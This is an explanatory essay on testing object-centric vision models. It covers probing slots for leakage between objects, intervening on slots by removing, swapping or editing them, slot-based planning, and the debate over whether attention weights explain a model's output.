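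### Why common attribute probes miss leakage

Many papers that use probes test each slot only on its own object. *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (2021) describes the standard procedure. One small network predicts a full set of properties from each slot. The researcher matches each prediction to a true object, either by comparing masks or by finding the pairing with the lowest error, and scores it against that object alone.

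In the table of invented cases, this procedure would give the first two slots the same score of 0.95, although the second slot also describes another ball almost perfectly. Pairing by lowest error also favours the model, because it picks the objects that the slots predict best. The procedure is useful for testing whether an object's properties are available in its slot, but it doesn't test whether they are kept separate from those of other objects.

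The same limitation applies to the probes Jiang and colleagues used to compare OC-SlotSSM and SAVi, and to the evaluation of MetaSlot, the model with a variable number of slots. Liu and colleagues trained a small network to predict each object's category and bounding box from its slot on COCO photographs, and MetaSlot did better than the baseline on both. This could mean that its slots were cleaner, or that they held more information of every kind.

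*Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (2026) tests a wider range of slot contents by having a language model answer questions from the slots, such as whether an object exists or how two objects relate. This is closer to how people might use slots, but a correct answer about a red ball could draw on any of the slots. The paper also uses gradients to find the slots that most influenced an answer, which helps locate the information the language model used but would miss information it didn't need.

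### Probing every slot for every object

A full test requires a probe for every pairing of slot and object. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) comes close by training a separate linear probe on each slot to predict an agent's actions. In models with up to eight slots, the useful information was concentrated in one slot. With more slots, it was in a closely linked pair, and joining the two improved the agent's performance. Probing only the best slot would have missed this division.

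The results form a table with slots along one side and objects along the other. High scores for matched pairs show that the slots hold their own objects, and high scores elsewhere suggest leakage. The threshold for leakage depends on how closely the objects' properties are already related. If a red ball always appears with a green one, a slot that holds only the red ball still reveals the other ball's colour. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), which concerns networks that predict through human-named concepts, therefore counts information as leakage only if it goes beyond what the true labels already share.

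Correcting for correlations between the true labels can remove apparent leakage between slots. *Attribute-Conditioned Multimodal Slot Factorization for Controllable Fashion Retrieval* (2026) describes a model with four slots for attributes of clothing, such as colour and pattern. Linear probes that predicted one attribute from another attribute's slot scored 0.671 on average, where chance is 0.5. The label correlations alone were enough to account for a score of 0.690, so the probes found no leakage, though a nonlinear probe might still find some.

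For the bouncing balls, a probe could use each slot to predict the position and velocity of the nearest other ball. The baseline should be a second probe that receives the true recent path of the slot's own ball. That path already contains some information about the other balls, because two balls can't occupy the same place and a ball that suddenly changes direction when it isn't near a wall has hit another ball.

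Any score above this baseline would show that the slot holds extra information, which isn't necessarily a fault in a model that has to predict collisions. Colour would be a stricter test in Blinking Color Balls, where one ball's colour has no effect on how another moves. In plain SlotSSM, probing the memory at each layer would also help show which information came from the encoder and which the slot mixer added later.

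## Changing slots to test what the model uses

A researcher can find out what the model itself does with a slot by changing the slot substantially, running the rest of the model and comparing the new output with the original. This can test the strongest claim about a slot map, that the model uses each slot as an object. Derivatives describe the effects of tiny changes to a slot, and probes describe what another network can read from it.

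### Removing a slot

In an alpha-mixing decoder, the researcher can leave one slot out of the softmax, so that the other slots' weights grow to fill the gap. Suppose slot k has weight wₖ and colour cₖ at a pixel, and the other slots would paint the colour m without it. The pixel changes by

m − [wₖcₖ + (1 − wₖ)m] = wₖ(m − cₖ)

If the removed slot has a weight of 0.9 and outputs white (1), and the others would output black (0), the pixel drops from 0.9 to 0. If the others would also output white, the pixel doesn't change. Removing one of two redundant slots can therefore have almost no effect, so the researcher should also try removing both.

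An alpha-mixing decoder's formula uses only the weights and the slots' separate images, so removing a slot adds little to what the decoder already shows. Removal is a better test of a Transformer decoder, where a slot's content can reach a pixel through other positions. To remove a slot from this kind of decoder, the researcher blocks it in every cross-attention layer. If the map is right, the ball disappears and the rest of the frame stays the same. As a control, removing another slot with a region of similar size should leave the ball in place.

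The decoder may never have rendered a scene with a slot missing, and training puts little constraint on what the background slot renders behind a ball. A dark hole where the ball was may therefore only reflect the unusual input. Replacing the slot with zeros is even riskier than removing it, because a key of zeros gets a score of 0 in cross-attention. If two other slots have scores of −1 and −2, the "removed" slot gets two thirds of the weight.

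### Replacing a slot with one from another scene

Replacing a slot allows a more specific prediction. If a slot holds one ball, substituting it for a slot in another scene should make that ball appear, usually at its old position, because most slots record position. The ball from the replaced slot should disappear, and everything else should stay the same. As a control, the researcher can insert a different slot from the same donor scene, which may disturb the image just as much but shouldn't produce the same ball.

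Each donor slot comes from a real frame, but the combination can still be unnatural, with two balls in the same place or shadows that don't match. In models with learned starting vectors, the donor should have the same slot number as the slot it replaces, since slots with different numbers may encode objects differently.

Recombining slots was one of the main aims of SLATE, a 2021 model with an autoregressive decoder. Singh and colleagues grouped slots from many images into a library of visual concepts, then picked slots from the library and decoded them together. They judged the results by asking people which images they preferred and by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. On CLEVR, FID was 63.8 for Slot Attention with an alpha-mixing decoder and 41.6 for SLATE, and people preferred SLATE's images 85% of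 the time. On a textured version of CLEVR, the scores were 195.8 and 93.8, and people preferred SLATE's images 99% of the time. On the simplest dataset, people had no clear preference.

These scores measure realism, not whether each slot changed only its own object. SLATE's reconstructions of ordinary CLEVR images were more realistic than Slot Attention's but less accurate, with a squared error of 50.0 against 29.6. A researcher should therefore compare an edited image with the model's own reconstruction from the unedited slots rather than with the real frame.

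An autoregressive decoder adds another difficulty because one changed patch can alter all the patches after it. Supplying the preceding patches from the original image would prevent this, but those patches still show the old object.

### Changing one attribute

A researcher can also try to change a ball's colour and leave its shape and position alone. Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026), in *LINSLOT*, tested whether such a change corresponds to the same direction in every slot. They made pairs of images that differed in one attribute of one object, such as a cube that was red in one image and blue in the other. Subtracting the object's slot in the first image from its slot in the second gives an estimate of the red-to-blue direction:

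δ = s_blue − s_red

They then estimated the direction again from a different object and computed the cosine similarity of the two estimates, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| Dataset | Model | Same change | Changes to different attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Easy | Slot Attention | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| CLEVR-Easy | Modified SLATE | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| CLEVR-Tex | Slot Diffusion | 0.64 | 0.17 |
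| MOVi-C | CODA | 0.22 | 0.10 |

This is good evidence of shared directions on the CLEVR datasets, although a cosine of 0.66 means that only 44% (0.66²) of one estimate's squared length lies along the other. The rest depends on the particular object or is noise. The evidence from MOVi-C is weak. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to slots that split or merge objects.

In the published examples, adding δ to a third object's slot and decoding it changed that object's colour or shape as intended. In a further experiment, slots were moved along the main axes of each attribute's differences, but only within the range of the dataset's real slots on each axis. This sensibly limits unnatural inputs, although a slot can be within the normal range on every axis and still have an unusual combination of values.

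The effects of these edits are shown only in pictures, so it is unclear how much the rest of each image changed. Two controls would help: adding the same δ to another object's slot, which should recolour that object instead, and adding a random vector of the same length, which should not produce a clean colour change.

### Changing a slot at one time step

Editing a slot at one moment can test whether a video model uses that slot to predict motion. Suppose ball B is at rest and ball A, 6 units to its left, moves towards it at 1 unit per frame. If the balls are treated as points, they collide after 6 frames. The researcher replaces A's slot with one from a video in which the same ball, at the same place, moves at half the speed. If the model uses the slot to predict motion, it should now predict the collision after 12 frames.

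If the model computes with the slots as objects, A's path should differ from the next frame on. B should look the same in both runs until frame 6, when it starts to move only in the unedited run. An equally large edit to the slot of a distant third ball should leave A and B unchanged. If B's pixels change immediately, A's slot may also hold information about B, or the unnatural input may be disrupting the exchange between slots.

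The edit has to reach the part of the model that carries information from one frame to the next. In SAVi, the researcher edits the corrected slots before they enter the predictor. In SlotSSM, each layer has its own memory, so the researcher has to edit the slot's memory in every layer. Editing only the vectors the decoder reads would change only one frame, unless the model takes the frame it draws as its next input. The model should also run without new real frames, because real frames would show A at its original speed and let the encoder undo the edit.

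Models that predict from earlier slots as well as current ones need more extensive edits, because a single edited slot would conflict with the unedited history. The predictor in *PlaySlot* (Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2025), for example, receives all the past slots. *PlaySlot* also allows a less disruptive intervention, which is to change an action vector instead of a slot. The model infers a vector for the action between two frames of unlabelled video and adds it to the slots before predicting the next ones. One version infers a separate action for each slot. Because the predictor receives such vectors throughout training, a new one is closer to its usual input than an overwritten slot. However, this intervention tests how well the action vector controls an object, and reveals less about what the slot contains.

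### Comparing changes inside and outside a region

For example, a frame might have 100 pixels, with the left ball's region covering 10 of them. Two models have identical slot maps. In each model, the researcher changes the left ball's slot and the right ball's slot by equal amounts, relative to how much slots normally vary, and records the average absolute change in brightness.

| Model and edited slot | Average change in left ball's region | Average change elsewhere | Share of total change in left ball's region |
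|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, left ball | 0.60 | 0.01 | 87% |
| Model 1, right ball | 0.02 | 0.07 | 3% |
| Model 2, left ball | 0.60 | 0.10 | 40% |
| Model 2, right ball | 0.30 | 0.07 | 32% |

In model 1, the left ball's region depends almost entirely on that ball's slot. In model 2, the right ball's slot affects this region half as much as the left ball's slot does, even though the attention map is clean. The averages alone would make model 2 look better than it is. Changing its left ball's slot changes pixels inside the region six times as much, on average, as pixels elsewhere, but there are nine times as many pixels elsewhere, so most of the total change is outside the region.

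An edit that moves a ball should change pixels at both the ball's old and new positions, so the region should include both. Shadows and reflections need separate treatment because a correct edit should change them too.

### Do better slots improve planning?

Changing a single slot can show that a model uses it, but not that dividing a scene by object makes the model better at any task. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* comes closer to testing whether it does, because its models use their predictions to plan actions. In the main task, PushT, an agent must push a T-shaped block into a target position.

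The researchers saved the SlotContrast encoder at several points during its training, when its slots were of different quality. For each version they trained the same kind of prediction model and used the same planner, which tries many action sequences and keeps those whose predicted slots come closest to the slots of the goal image:

J = (1/K) Σₖ ‖ẑₖ − zₖ,goal‖²

where ẑₖ is the predicted content of slot k.

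Planning success correlated strongly with slot quality (0.96 for FG-ARI and 0.94 for mBO) and levelled off once the slots were good. On a second task, moving a cube with a robot arm, success levelled off early. The slot-quality scores are less informative on this task because they mostly reflect the large arm rather than the cube that matters.

The correlation doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the scene by object. As the encoder trains, its slots may also hold more accurate information and keep the same objects more reliably. The planner compares slots that have the same number, so if two objects swapped slots between the current frame and the goal image, the comparison would be wrong even if every prediction were correct.

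A comparison with VideoSAUR, the encoder whose slots followed regions of space, points both ways:

| Encoder | Slots only | With robot-state input and slot masking |
|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| VideoSAUR | 74.7% | 85.3% |

The extra input is a direct reading of the robot's own state, and masking hides one slot during training so that the model has to predict it from the others. With slots alone, the better encoder led by 10 percentage points, or 15 of 150 attempts. With both additions, the poorly divided slots did as well as the good ones, so clean slots were helpful but not necessary.

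A model without slots can also be fairly robust to colour changes. When the colours of objects in PushT were changed, the slot model kept the highest success rates. DINO-WM, which has no slots and plans with pretrained image features, declined only moderately, but LeWM, which compresses each frame into one vector and learns its features from scratch, failed badly. The pretrained features probably explain much of this pattern.

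A better test would change how the slots divide the information without changing the information itself. For two slots, one could train the prediction model on

s₁′ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and s₂′ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

These mixed slots contain all the information in the originals, and the planner's distance J stays the same for any given prediction, but each mixed slot describes two objects. If planning got worse, the likely reason would be that the slots no longer separate the objects.

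### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have long disagreed about whether attention weights explain a text model's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) examined recurrent networks that classify texts or answer questions about them. The attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much removing the word changed the output. Jain and Wallace could also replace a trained model's attention weights with very different ones and get nearly the same output. They argued that if two sets of weights give the same answer, neither can be taken as the reason for it.

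Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They pointed out that a network learns to compute its attention weights together with its other parts, so weights substituted after training don't describe a model that training would produce. They trained whole models to give similar outputs with different attention instead, which was harder than substituting weights. They also found that giving the original weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately improved its predictions, so the weights contained useful information about the task. In their view, an explanation can also be useful without being the only possible one.

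I think each side is right about a different claim. Wiegreffe and Pinter give good reasons to treat attention as evidence of what a model has learned. But Jain and Wallace's objection still applies to anyone who reads a weight as the size of a word's effect. In a recurrent network, the vector for one word already contains information about its neighbours, just as a slot can contain information about another object.

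### Attention maps that miss a change

*STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal change that attention maps hardly show. In robot controllers that turn camera images and written instructions into actions, the method carries a running average of earlier layers' updates into the last third of the layers. This directly changes the hidden states but not the attention weights.

To measure the effect, they painted over the object that the robot needed and computed

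‖h_masked − h‖ / ‖h‖

where h is the hidden state used to produce the action. At layer 18, this rose from 0.056 to 0.087 with their method. The attention maps looked much the same, and the share of attention on the object barely changed.

Zhao and colleagues also painted over background areas of the same size. Without their method, masking the object had 1.81 times as much effect as this control, and the ratio rose to 1.98 with the method. These ratios imply that the effect of the control also rose, from about 0.031 to 0.044. Much of the increase in the effect of masking the object therefore came from a general rise in sensitivity to the image, and only part was specific to the object. Even so, the model did change, and the attention maps did not show it.

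In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used interventions to distinguish computations that look alike in attention maps. An attention sink is a position that receives most of the attention from many other positions. The sink may supply information to all of those positions, or it may supply almost nothing, which lets them attend somewhere without changing their own content.

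One experiment used a small two-layer network trained to copy information from one position, the source, to every other position. Both layers attended strongly to the source. The experiment then changed the source's value vector in one layer at a time while keeping that layer's attention weights fixed. The donor test inserted the source's value from another example and tested whether the output then matched what that example's information should produce.

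| Measurement | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on the source | 93% | 97% |
| Error before any change | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Error with the source's value set to zero | 4.37 | 3.07 |
| Error with another position's value set to zero | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Error against donor's answer, before replacement | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Error against donor's answer, after replacement | 1.87 | 0.23 |

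The donor test revealed which layer carried the information to be copied, while the attention weights and the zeroing test did not. Inserting an ordinary value from the donor example into the second layer changed the output by about as much, but the error against the donor's answer was 2.12, so the result depended on the specific content. Fesser and colleagues warn that zeroing is not a selective test, because it can destroy other information that later layers need.

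In large pretrained image models, most of what some sinks supplied was the same for every image. Zeroing these sinks changed the output considerably, but replacing their values with donor values from another image had much less effect. Zeroing alone might have suggested that they passed on information about the image.

### What applies to slot decoders

Cross-attention decoders could have sinks too, because the weights at each position must sum to one even when a layer has nothing useful to add. Suppose a position gives slot C a weight of 0.8 and slot A a weight of 0.2, but C's value vector has a length of 0.02 and A's has a length of 1. C's contribution then has a length of 0.016, and A's has a length of 0.2. The map shows C's colour at that position, although nearly all the added content comes from A. Checking the lengths of the value vectors would reveal this. An alpha-mixing decoder doesn't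 have this problem, because giving weight to a slot that paints black makes the pixel darker.

Editing a slot can change the model's output even if the attention map stays the same. For example, if a researcher replaces a red ball's slot with that of a green ball in the same place, the ball in the picture should turn green without any change in the map.

In other respects, slot decoders are easier to interpret than the models in these studies. In the robot controllers and image models, image information can bypass a given attention map by many routes. A slot decoder that starts from position codes gets all its information about the current frame from a handful of slots. This bottleneck makes its weights more informative, especially in alpha-mixing decoders and the Slot Mixer. The effect is weaker in stacked Transformer decoders and in decoders that receive the true preceding patches.

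The bottleneck applies to the slots as a group, so it guarantees that the information needed to draw a ball came from some slot, but not that it came from the slot whose colour covers the ball in the attention map. Replacing each slot in turn, while holding the others fixed, can show which one supplied the information.
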